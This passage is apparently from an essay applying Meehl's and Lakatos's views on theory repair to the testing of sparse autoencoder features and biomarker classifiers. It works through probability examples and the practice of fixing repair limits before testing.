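Meehl's condition is about whether it makes sense to spend months adjusting a theory and its auxiliary assumptions, not about whether to check that a test worked. Every theory starts without a record of successful predictions, and it would be foolish to abandon a good idea because a freezer broke during its first test. Anyone may check the freezer log, whatever the theory's record, provided that they would have checked it just as carefully after a success.

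The earlier formula supports his view. Suppose again that seven other premises each have a probability of 90%. A theory that starts at 80% because of past successes still has a probability of 68% after a failure, so the fault is probably in another premise and is worth looking for. A feature-based claim that starts at 5% falls to about 3%. The failure hardly changes its probability, but the claim was already improbable, and a dictionary with thousands of features contains many other candidates to try.

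A network's accurate predictions lend only limited support to a new feature found inside it, or to any other particular claim about the world, because the transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law. The track record of the method used to choose the feature would be better evidence. If eight of ten features that a laboratory chose in the same way had passed risky tests, there would be good reason to double-check a failure of the eleventh. As far as the studies discussed here show, no laboratory has published such a record for sparse autoencoder features in biology.

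Goodfire's fragment length classifier is an intermediate case. It did better than chance in a second cohort, which many proposed biomarkers never do, but nobody had predicted its AUROC there and the cohort had only 25 people. If it fails in a larger cohort, the earlier result would justify checking whether the new laboratory processed the blood differently, but not choosing new variables and still calling it the same classifier.

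Lakatos's standards also set no deadline for giving up on a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for one more repair. Laboratories can set their own limit by deciding before the first test how many repairs they will allow. They can also count each repair as another attempt, since every new version gives a false claim another chance to pass by luck.
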